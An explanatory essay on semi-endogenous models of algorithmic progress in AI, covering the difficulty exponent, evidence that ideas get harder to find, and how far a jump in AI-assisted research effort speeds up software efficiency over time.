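# Diminishing Returns to Research Effort and AI-Accelerated Labor in Models of Algorithmic Progress

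## Algorithmic progress and the equation used to model it

Algorithmic progress is the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. When researchers find a better network design, training procedure or selection of training text, the next model can reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines algorithmic progress by this reduction in computation. Its essay on the subject calls it "software progress" instead, because better data may account for more of the gain than new algorithms do.

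Forecasters care about the pace of this work because AI systems now do part of it. How much AI speeds up the work, and for how long, depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists had an equation for this relationship well before anyone applied it to AI.

### Counting progress in compute saved

An open contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is a small-scale example of algorithmic progress. Contestants train a language model of at most 124 million active parameters until its error in predicting unseen web text falls to a fixed value. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest program holds the record. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The last program reaches the same performance with about one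 thirty-first of the chip time, or roughly five doublings of efficiency in 22 months.

The contest is only a small-scale test. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* points out that the contest misses improvements whose value depends on scale, and that contestants tune their programs to the benchmark. METR also cautions that training a model this small is probably very different from training one a thousand times larger.

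Software efficiency, written S, measures such savings. S equals 1 at a chosen reference date and reaches 10 when developers need a tenth of the compute to achieve the same capability. In the speedrun, S rose from 1 to about 31.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by S. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave the example that one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If each factor grows by some multiple in a year, effective compute grows by the product of the two multiples. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast discussed below, starts from software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.

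The growth rate of S is very uncertain. The studies that Epoch AI collected, which mostly concern the initial training of language models, have central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. One study's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Data are limited because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks stop being informative once models do well on them. The essay's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

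Using a single number for S also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the savings from some improvements vary with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. Some of the measured growth in S may therefore come from a few old ideas saving a larger proportion of compute as training runs get bigger, without any new discovery. The standard equation nevertheless attributes all growth in S to research.

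### The law of motion

Research has two main inputs. Research labor (L) is the work that people and AI systems put into improving algorithms. Experiment compute is the computing power on which they test ideas, as distinct from the power that trains the final model. Research effort (R) is the useful flow that results when the two combine, after losses such as several teams doing the same thing. The equation then links effort to progress:

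dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency is rising at a given moment. On the right, R is research effort at that moment, in units that absorb any constant. The term S^(1−β) stands for the effect of everything researchers have found so far, and β, the difficulty exponent, sets how that effect works. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, which is usually the more interesting quantity:

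growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

If β is zero, the growth rate depends only on effort. If β is positive, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as S increases.

If β = 0.5 and R = 0.7, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the growth rate at S = 1 is 0.7, or 70 percent a year with continuous compounding. Over one month, S rises from 1 to about 1.058, a gain of 5.8 percent. If S has reached 4 and effort has not changed, the factor S^(−0.5) is one half, so the growth rate is 35 percent a year. A month of work then takes S from 4 to about 4.117, a gain of 2.9 percent. The monthly gain has doubled in absolute terms, because S is larger, but halved in proportional terms. Research effort would have to double to bring growth back to 70 percent a year.

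The same arithmetic gives the time between doublings. Raising S from 1 to some higher level takes a total research effort, summed over time, of (S^β − 1)/β. With R held at 0.7, the first doubling takes 1.2 years, the second 1.7 and the third 2.4. Each takes 2^β times as long as the one before, or about 1.41 times here. That ratio is the most useful way to read β. A value of 1 would mean that every doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, and a value of 0.2 that it takes 15 percent more.

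β also depends on what S counts. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that for many measures of performance it is unclear whether to put the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential into the equation. Their test is whether exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponential growth in the quantity. Compute saved plausibly passes, and it is the measure that AI forecasters use. But a β that someone estimated for compute savings does not carry over to, say, scores on an exam.

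### Why a steady trend can hide rising difficulty

Under the equation, S can climb in a straight line on a logarithmic chart either because each doubling is about as easy as the one before, or because the work gets harder and researchers put in more of it.

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. The growth rate of S is R × S^(−β), and it can stay constant only if S^β grows exactly as fast as R. Since S^β grows at β times the rate of S, this requires

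growth rate of S = n/β

The growth rate of software efficiency, S, tends toward n/β. If S grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than research effort and growth slows; the reverse happens if S grows more slowly. With β = 0.5 and effort growing 35 percent a year, S ends up growing 70 percent a year, which with continuous compounding means it doubles about once a year.

A world with β = 0 and effort fixed at 0.7 would produce exactly the same line on the chart. The two cases would differ only if effort stopped growing. The growth rate would then stay the same with β = 0, but with β = 0.5 it would start to fall at once and reach 35 percent a year in just under three years. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires data on research effort as well as on S.

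*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the best-known case, Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip grew steadily for decades, at about 35 percent a year, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Over about 40 years, that rise works out to about 7 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, the figure Jones reports.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar comparison for AI, between the rate of software progress and growth in the number of human researchers. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the inputs are counted. Erdil and colleagues warn that counting researchers can leave out experiment compute, which has also grown and may have caused some of the progress.

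The rule implies that if AI assistance causes a one-time jump in research effort, the growth rate rises immediately but does not stay higher, because S rises sooner to levels where further improvement is harder. Exponential growth stays faster only if effort keeps growing.

### From growth economics to AI forecasts

The equation began as a modification of Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth. In Romer's model, ideas drive growth because any number of people can use an idea once someone has found it. His version corresponds to β = 0, so an economy with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this prediction. In the modified model, known as a semi-endogenous model, research is still the source of growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on parameters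 set outside the model, including population growth. Economists later fitted the same equation to individual technologies such as computing hardware, crops and medicines.

The semi-endogenous equation entered AI forecasting as a replacement for the assumption that software improves at a steady exponential rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when training runs would be large enough to produce human-level AI, made that assumption. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report instead made progress depend on research, with one semi-endogenous equation for software and another for hardware. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson combined Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation. In the resulting loop, more effective compute lets AI perform more research tasks, and the extra research raises software efficiency, which increases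 effective compute again.

Davidson studied takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. The report measures it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasted about 12 years if AI did none of the research and about 5 years if AI did some of it.

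Davidson fitted the software equation to two historical estimates. One was an estimate of growth in research spending that Davidson called shaky. The other was a doubling of software efficiency every 2.5 years, which was deliberately cautious at the time and is far slower than the estimates Epoch AI has since collected. The fit implied that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Davidson expected cumulative spending to grow 25 percent a year once investors saw the potential, so software efficiency would grow at 25 × 1.25, or about 31 percent a year. If spending counts directly as effort, this growth rate is n/β with β = 0.8.

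Later models apply the same law under different assumptions. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case in which AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to software efficiency. *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, includes semi-endogenous software and hardware research in a model of the whole economy. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) begin their model at full automation of AI research and hold compute fixed.

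*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It also extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, whereas Davidson and Cotra started from comparisons with the brain. METR then simplified the model, reducing its 33 parameters to 8. These forecasts differ in many of their assumptions, but they all inherited the same equation, so any agreement about diminishing returns is weaker evidence than it may seem.

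### Notation

S, R and β keep the meanings above, and n is always the growth rate of research effort. The parallelization exponent λ measures how much research effort increases when more labor works in parallel. If labor L is the only input, R is proportional to L^λ, so at λ = 0.5, quadrupling labor doubles research effort. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If labor grows at rate m, research effort grows at rate λm, and the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λm/β, or r × m.

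The literature is not this tidy. The same letters appear in most of the models with different jobs.

| Source | Software efficiency or stock of ideas | Research input | Differences from the notation here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A | R | R is the number of researchers, before the exponent λ; some of Jones's papers write φ for 1 − β |
| Erdil and colleagues | A | I | I is the input before λ; r = λ/β, as here |
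| Epoch AI | A | E | E is research effort before λ |
| Davidson and Houlden | S | R | R comes before λ; α is labor's exponent inside R; r = λα/β |
| METR | S | R | R already includes all exponents; α is the returns to labor and ζ the returns to compute |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses another variant of the equation, in which experiment compute, written as E, is the only input. Its λ therefore measures returns to compute, not crowding among researchers.

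The conflicting definitions of r are the most likely to mislead. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Erdil and colleagues would report an r of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden would report 0.6 for the same research process if labor's exponent α is 0.5 and experiment compute accounts for the rest. These figures fall on either side of 1, the threshold above which progress keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of compute. Davidson and Houlden's r is the right one to compare with that threshold when experiments need compute that AI labor cannot replace.

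## How ideas get harder to find

Ideas get harder to find when β is above zero, meaning that each proportional improvement in a technology takes more effort than the last. Researchers may still make as many discoveries as before. Economists measure the increasing difficulty with research productivity, which is the proportional growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. For software efficiency, research productivity is the factor S^(−β).

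Extra researchers can also add little because they duplicate each other's experiments, or because they may run short of something they need, such as compute. These problems don't depend on how much the field has already discovered. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls crowding the "stepping-on-toes effect" and rising difficulty the "fishing-out effect". If a lab sends half its researchers home, those who remain duplicate less work and have more compute each, so output per person rises at once. But the earlier discoveries have still been made, so the next doubling of S takes as much effort as before. β describes only the fishing-out effect.

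### Causes of rising difficulty

Researchers tend to try easy, promising changes first, and they can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: developers removed duplicated text from web training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A lab that has done both has to look elsewhere for its next efficiency gain.

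The knowledge needed to reach the frontier also grows, so newcomers have to either train for longer or specialize more narrowly. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that both explanations are intuitive, but argues that economists should rule out other causes before concluding anything about ideas themselves.

Some technologies also approach a limit. The standard equation leaves this out, because with a constant β enough effort can take S to any level. Ord points to the logistic equation as a simple way to add a ceiling, K:

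growth rate of S = k × (1 − S/K)

Here k is the growth rate when S is far below the ceiling K. β is no longer constant if we define it at each point as the percentage fall in the growth rate for a 1 percent rise in S. It equals (S/K)/(1 − S/K), which is about 0.1 when S is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, 1 at the halfway point and 9 at nine tenths. Research could therefore look easy for many doublings of S and become extremely hard within about three more. A low β in past data is weak evidence that no limit is near, though Ord notes that a ceiling could also lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

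Past discoveries also help researchers by giving them better tools and more parts to combine, which offsets some of the growing difficulty. β measures the difficulty that remains. If β is above 1, the help is so weak that the same effort adds less to S as S rises, even in absolute terms.

New approaches can suddenly change how hard ideas are to find. Erdil and colleagues describe a jump in the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A smooth curve can at best describe the average of such jumps and the slower periods between them.

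### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

The most influential evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They looked for cases where they could measure both a technology's progress and the research aimed at it. For most cases, they calculated an "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates, so that higher salaries would not count as more research.

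Their best-known case is Moore's law, with the 18-fold rise in research effort described above. For crops, they compared growth in US yields with public and private research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. A narrow measure of effort covers work on better seeds, and a broader one adds crop protection. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research effort mostly grew much faster.

In medicine, they counted the new drugs that US regulators approved. Research effort rose 9-fold from 1970. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and was still down by a factor of 5 in 2014. They also compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications on those diseases. By this measure, research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3.

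"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares individual companies' research spending with their growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per employee. For the whole US economy, it uses total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by measured labor and capital. The paper concludes that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same growth rate.

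The table below uses a cautious version of these estimates from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. This version assumes that researchers' wages rose one percentage point a year faster than the college wage. Under the paper's main assumption, the annual change in research productivity is one percentage point lower in every row. The last column is calculated from β.

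| Field | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β | Effort for a doubling, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Semiconductor industry productivity | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| US farm productivity, US research | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
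| Soybean yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.3% | 5.5 | 45 times |
| Cotton yields, seed and crop protection research | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |
| New drug approvals | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Individual firms, four measures | three decades | −3.4% to −13.5% | 0.8 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 3.2 times |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |

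Research productivity is the technology's level raised to the power −β, so it falls β times as fast as the technology improves. For soybeans, research productivity fell 6.3 percent a year while yields grew about 1.15 percent a year, so β is 6.3 divided by 1.15, or about 5.5.

Research productivity in chips fell almost as quickly, at 5.8 percent a year, but chip density grew 35 percent a year, so β is only about 0.2. The difference in β between the two fields comes almost entirely from how fast each technology improved. Soybean yields rose by only about 60 percent over the 40 years, so the figure of 45 times is an extrapolation to a doubling that did not happen within the data.

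This makes it risky to borrow a β from another field. Even low estimates put growth in AI software efficiency at 3-fold a year, far faster than anything in the table. Chip density is the closest case, and it has the lowest positive β. Bloom and colleagues' evidence is good reason to expect a β above zero for AI software, but it does not establish how far above.

They also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles research effort. If crowding makes each additional researcher contribute less, the figures in the table are β/λ rather than β. With λ at 0.4, the economy's β would be 1 instead of 2.5. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of published estimates, which found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas but fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. Those findings suggest that crowding accounts for a good part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues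 attribute to ideas getting harder to find.

### Objections to the definition of an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the chip result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as raising chip density by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that chips had become 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so adding another 32 million times the original density unsurprisingly took more people than the first doubling did. Alston and Pardey (2022) also challenge this definition in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, mainly with evidence from US agriculture.

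Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They call their definition a convenient one and suggest that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That is the relevant question for forecasting software efficiency, because a forecaster who wants to know how long the next doubling will take needs to know how much effort it requires, but not how many ideas it contains. The objection is stronger against popular summaries of the paper than against its use in the equation.

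The choice of unit still affects comparisons between fields. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in added years of life because life expectancy rises roughly in a straight line. They used percentage growth for crop yields, which, according to Guzey and colleagues, also rise in a straight line. Growth in a straight line means a falling percentage growth rate, so research productivity in crops would have declined even if research effort had stayed constant.

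Measuring chip progress by transistor counts makes the estimated fall in research productivity conservative. The blog Nintil notes that other measures of computing progress, such as the speed of a single processing thread, have slowed while transistor counts kept rising exponentially. Research productivity must have fallen further by those measures.

### Whether the data measure research effort

Dividing research spending by wages doesn't give the number of researchers because, as the OECD points out, research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. College wages are also an imperfect measure of researchers' wages. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less able, and the college wage would then rise more slowly than the wage of a researcher of constant ability. This would overstate both the growth in research effort and the fall in research productivity.

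One way to correct for this is to assume faster wage growth, as the table does. Bloom and colleagues also tried dividing spending by GDP per person, which gave a β of 2.6 for the economy and left the β for chips at 0.2. The number of full-time US researchers closely tracks their main spending measure. The number of researchers across the OECD rose 3.4-fold after 1981, and using that count would make the fall in research productivity about as large or larger. The decline therefore does not come from one particular wage series.

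These checks cannot detect a change in the ability of researchers themselves, or in how much of their work concerns the technology being measured. Guzey and colleagues tried to work out how much such changes could matter for chips:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the 18-fold rise in effort to 8-fold. Bloom and colleagues report this figure themselves.
- If half the remaining research had nothing to do with chip density, the rise falls to 4-fold.
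- If talent moved into software and the average researcher became a quarter as productive, it disappears.
- If aging, bureaucratic firms then made research twice as difficult, effective effort halved.

The 8-fold figure would lower β from about 0.19 to 0.14. Lowering it to zero also requires the assumptions about relevance and talent, which are guesses. Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Their exercise casts doubt on the size of the decline but gives little reason to think there was no decline.

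The estimate of β can also be too low. Erdil and colleagues note that a count of researchers can miss better equipment and discoveries from neighboring fields, as well as experiment compute. If those inputs grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort grew faster than measured, and the true β is higher. Bloom and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered the falling price of light. They dropped the case because they could not construct a series for all the relevant research, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Their sample therefore leans toward technologies with clear boundaries, where outside discoveries may matter less.

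### Other explanations for slow economic growth

Research could get harder within each field without getting harder overall if new fields kept opening. Guzey and colleagues observe that someone who studied gears or vacuum tubes a century ago could not have foreseen the transistor. Bloom and colleagues respond by considering an extreme case in which existing products never improve and all growth comes from inventing new ones. Growth in the whole economy then measures research output, and by that measure research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s.

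That response relies on total factor productivity as a measure of innovation, which Guzey and colleagues reject. US total factor productivity fell about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16 percent. Recessions affect the statistic, and it captures little of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. But it can also overstate the contribution of new ideas, since part of its growth may come from better use of existing resources, as Erdil and colleagues note.

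Measurement error is unlikely to reverse the direction of a 41-fold decline, but it could change the value of β. If technology had always improved twice as fast as the statistics show, research productivity would still have fallen at the same annual rate, but the economy's β would be about 1.25 instead of 2.5.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer a different explanation for the slow growth. Using Census Bureau records on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the effect of research on a firm's output and the return on an extra dollar of research both rose sharply. They infer that innovations also became obsolete faster, which they attribute to rivals' research becoming more effective too. Because of this faster obsolescence, each firm's stock of useful research builds up more slowly and adds less to productivity growth.

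Higher returns for firms do not show that technological progress got easier, because a firm may earn a lot from a small advance if its slightly better product takes many customers from a rival. Still, if fast turnover explains part of the slowdown, the economy's β overstates how much harder ideas have become. There is less reason to expect this bias in software efficiency. When a new training method replaces an old one, S rises by whatever the new method saves beyond the old, regardless of which company loses its advantage.

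Patent records also suggest that something other than a shortage of ideas slowed the economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows US firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research input increased, while the relationship between firms' patenting and their productivity growth stayed fairly steady. An earlier version from 2025 found little evidence that all firms shared a decline in high-quality patenting. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

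Patents are an awkward measure because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, changes in the law can alter what a patent represents. The steady relationship between patents and productivity makes it less likely that firms were just filing more trivial patents. But a researcher can produce more patents than before even while each doubling of a technology takes more work, so these results are more relevant to the causes of slow economic growth than to β for a particular technology.

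## Instantaneous speed-up and realised progress

If AI doubled the research effort behind algorithms and kept it doubled, software efficiency would immediately start rising twice as fast, but with β above zero its growth would then slow. After a year, a lab would typically have made less than two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The immediate doubling is an instantaneous speed-up, a ratio between two rates at one moment. Realised progress is the improvement that builds up over the year. Forecasters describe both as progress going so many "times faster", but the two can differ by a factor of ten or more when the speed-up is large.

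### The progress multiplier in AI 2027

A widely discussed measure of the speed-up is the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define in *Takeoff Forecast*. The forecast is part of the research behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The multiplier compares a leading AI project that uses AI in its research with one that is not allowed to use AI to speed up algorithmic progress. If the second project needs N weeks to make as much algorithmic progress as the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

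In the project without AI, researchers may still generate training data with existing models and run experiments on those models, but they may not have AI choose, design or carry out the experiments. Neither project may scale up its training compute by more than about 1 percent, so the multiplier covers algorithms only. The number of human researchers follows its past trend, so the baseline does not change if a company hires fewer people because AI does their work.

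In terms of the standard equation, the multiplier m is research effort with AI divided by research effort without it. Both projects start from the same software efficiency, so the difficulty factor S^(−β) cancels out. The project with AI then makes progress m times as fast.

This works well when both periods are short. With a multiplier of 5, one week with AI corresponds to five weeks without it, and the human workforce hardly grows in five weeks. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also apply the multiplier to far more capable AI, up to a value of 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. One week with such a system would correspond to 2,000 weeks, or 38 years, without it if human research effort stayed constant, but to less than 5 years if that effort doubled annually.

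This discrepancy depends on how much the human workforce grows in the meantime, not on rising difficulty. Under the standard equation, a given rise in S takes the same total effort however quickly researchers supply it, so difficulty is the same for both projects between the same two levels of S. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the workforce fixed when they estimate how long humans alone would take to get from one AI milestone to the next, but let it follow its trend when they define the multiplier. They call their clarifications inelegant and are unsure whether they chose the best baseline.

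### Unaided humans at the frontier and the world without AI

Over longer periods, "faster than without AI" can mean faster than unaided humans at the same frontier, who have everything the AI-assisted lab has discovered but must continue without AI. It can also mean faster than progress at the same date in a world that never had AI help. That world has a lower S, so its next improvements are easier to find.

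The two comparisons can give quite different speed-ups. Suppose β is 0.5, AI doubles research effort, and the AI-assisted lab's S is now four times as high as in the world without AI. Each unit of effort then produces half as much proportional growth for the lab, which offsets its doubled effort, so S grows at the same percentage rate in both worlds. Compared with the world without AI, there is no longer a speed-up. But if the lab lost its AI systems, its growth rate would halve, so the speed-up compared with unaided humans at the same frontier is still 2.

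Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their multiplier as relative to the speed of unaided humans, which fits the frontier comparison. Davidson and Houlden instead compare software progress just after full automation with its pace in 2020–2024. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) similarly compares the first period of AI-driven progress with the last period of human-driven progress. It separately considers whether each later advance comes faster than the one before. If growth had been steady until AI help arrived, all of these measures would give the same value on the first day and different values afterwards.

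The two comparisons also require different evidence. Taking AI tools away from some researchers and measuring how much they slow down provides evidence about the frontier comparison. For the comparison with a world without AI, the relevant evidence is a change in the trend of software efficiency. Nobody can observe that world once labs use AI, so forecasters usually extrapolate the earlier trend instead.

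### The effect of a permanent jump in research effort

The results below show how quickly the two comparisons diverge. They follow from the standard equation, not from a published forecast.

Suppose research effort is R0 at the start and grows at rate n. AI then multiplies it by m, permanently. The equation becomes

dS/dt = m × R0 × e^(nt) × S^(1−β)

Multiplying both sides by β × S^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of S^β and removes S from the right side:

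d(S^β)/dt = β × m × R0 × e^(nt)

So S^β rises in proportion to the effort that researchers have put in. If S0 is the starting level of software efficiency, its growth rate just before the jump is g0 = R0 × S0^(−β). Adding up the effort from the start to time t gives

S(t)^β = S0^β × [1 + β × g0 × m × (e^(nt) − 1)/n]

The growth rate of S is m × g0 at the start. It then tends toward n/β, the same long-run rate as without AI.

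The formula gets simpler if S was already growing at its steady rate, because g0 is then equal to n/β and the terms outside m cancel:

S(t)^β = S0^β × [1 + m × (e^(nt) − 1)]

On the old trend, S^β would have grown by a factor of e^(ny) after y years. Setting the two equal shows how many years of the old trend the lab has covered after t years with AI:

y = ln(1 + m × (e^(nt) − 1))/n

These are trend-years, a natural unit for realised progress. When t is large, y is very close to t + ln(m)/n, so the lab ends up ln(m)/n years ahead of the old trend and then advances at the old rate.

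The AI-assisted lab always has the research effort that the world without AI will have ln(m)/n years later. Eventually the early history matters little, so the lab's lead in progress is also about ln(m)/n years. Each doubling of m adds one doubling time of research effort to the lead.

### A worked example with effort doubling every year

If research effort doubles every year, the formula becomes

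y = log2(1 + m × (2^t − 1))

For m = 2, this gives 1.58 trend-years after one year and 2.81 after two, with a final lead of one year. For m = 10, it gives 3.46 and 4.95, with a final lead of 3.3 years.

The first of these results is easy to check by counting effort. If effort without AI totals one unit in the first year, it totals two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. A lab with doubled effort supplies two units in its first year. Without AI, matching that takes the whole first year plus half of the second year's work, which takes 0.58 of the second year because effort grows during it. A lab with ten times the effort supplies ten units in its first year. Without AI, the first seven units take three years and the remaining three take another 0.46 years.

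The table also covers larger jumps. The last column compares the pace of progress one year after the jump with the old trend.

| Jump in research effort (m) | Trend-years after one month | After one year | After two years | After five years | Final lead, in years | Pace after one year, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 2.81 | 5.98 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.46 | 4.95 | 8.28 | 3.3 | 1.82 |
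| 100 | 2.80 | 6.66 | 8.23 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.92 | 9.97 | 11.6 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 2.00 |

A tenfold jump gives about eight months of ordinary progress in the first month, but by the end of the year the pace is less than twice the old trend. Under these assumptions, the pace after one year can't exceed twice the trend, however large the jump. A larger jump gets the lab further ahead, but most of the extra progress comes in the first few months.

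Research with AI at the frontier stays m times as fast as unaided humans would be there. If the lab in the tenfold case turned off its AI systems after a year, its pace would therefore fall from 1.82 times the old trend to 0.18 times. Its researchers would be working on improvements that the world without AI would not reach for another 2.5 years, and there would be too few of them to keep up the old pace. Over the next four years, this lead would shrink to about four months, because only a permanent increase in effort leaves a permanent lead.

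Someone who looked only at the trend in S could underestimate how much AI contributes. If AI doubles research effort, it accounts for half of the total, but a year later S would be growing only 1.33 times as fast as before. They might conclude from that growth rate that AI had added only a third to research effort.

An annual doubling of effort is close to what METR assumes for the next few years. In its model, the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If the returns to labor and compute are in the middle of METR's ranges, research effort would grow about 2.2-fold a year even without further automation. If software efficiency is also growing steadily at METR's rate of 5-fold a year, β would be about 0.5, which is within METR's range of 0.3 to 1.

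Slower growth in effort makes the speed-up last longer, because difficulty rises more slowly and takes longer to offset the extra effort. If effort grew 25 percent a year, a permanent doubling would produce 1.8 trend-years of progress in the first year and a final lead of 3.1 years. A tenfold increase would produce 5.6 trend-years in the first year and a final lead of about ten years.

β itself does not appear in the formula for trend-years. In a steady state, a higher β makes improvements harder to find, but it also means that the old trend was slower, and the two effects cancel. β does affect how much compute the lead saves, since S ends up m^(1/β) times as high as it would have been. A tenfold jump in effort eventually makes software 10 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been if β is 1, 100 times if β is 0.5 and about 2,150 times if β is 0.3. Each of these is 3.3 years of progress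 on its own trend.

### Using the result on a real estimate

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in April 2026, estimates an instantaneous speed-up. Anthropic had reported a productivity gain of about fourfold from its AI model Mythos Preview. Redwood thought it very unlikely that staff were working at four times their normal speed, but estimated the effect if they were. With no additional experiment compute, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Overall AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast, because Redwood attributes a third of it to larger training runs, which the faster staff would not affect.

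Redwood states that these figures leave out diminishing returns to research effort. If the 2.15-fold increase were permanent and effort doubled every year from a steady state, algorithmic progress would be 1.66 times its usual amount in the first year and 1.24 times in the second. With Redwood's weights, overall progress in those years would be about 1.4 and 1.2 times its usual amount.

According to Redwood, Anthropic treats a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration". A company could pass this safety threshold if it refers to the instantaneous rate, yet be far below it if it refers to progress made over a year. Doubling the instantaneous rate requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which Redwood estimates would take staff working 5.3 times as fast. Making two years of overall progress in the first year would require research effort to rise about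 4.7-fold at the start, which by the same conversion means staff working about 16 times as fast.

### When the speed-up lasts and when growth fades

If β is zero and research effort is otherwise constant, ten times the effort makes S grow ten times as fast indefinitely. A decade would then bring 100 trend-years of progress, compared with 13.3 in the worked example. A forecaster who multiplies the current growth rate by a fixed factor and extends the line for a decade is implicitly assuming that β is zero.

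For whole economies, the evidence against Romer's model also counts against this assumption. In a separate test of growth theories, published the same year as his semi-endogenous model, Jones (1995) also estimated that a permanent rise in the investment rate affects growth for only about eight to ten years.

Economists call the outcome in the worked example a level effect. In the standard version that Jones (2002) describes, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, but income stays higher than it would otherwise have been. Software efficiency follows the same pattern in the AI case, but could do so much faster, because AI research effort has been growing much faster than research effort in the economy as a whole.

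If research effort stops growing after the jump, progress eventually becomes slower than the old trend, even if the initial speed-up is large. Suppose effort had been doubling every year until AI multiplied it by ten, and it then stayed at that level. The lab would make 3.0 trend-years of progress in the first year and 0.9 in the second. Its pace would fall below the old trend after about 16 months. After ten years it would have made 6.1 trend-years of progress, compared with ten if effort had kept doubling without the jump.

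If effort were also constant in a world without AI, the lab with ten times the effort would still make ten years of that world's progress every year. But progress would be slowing in both worlds, so those ten years would contain less and less improvement. A claim that AI compresses ten years of research into one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the human workforce would have grown over the ten years.

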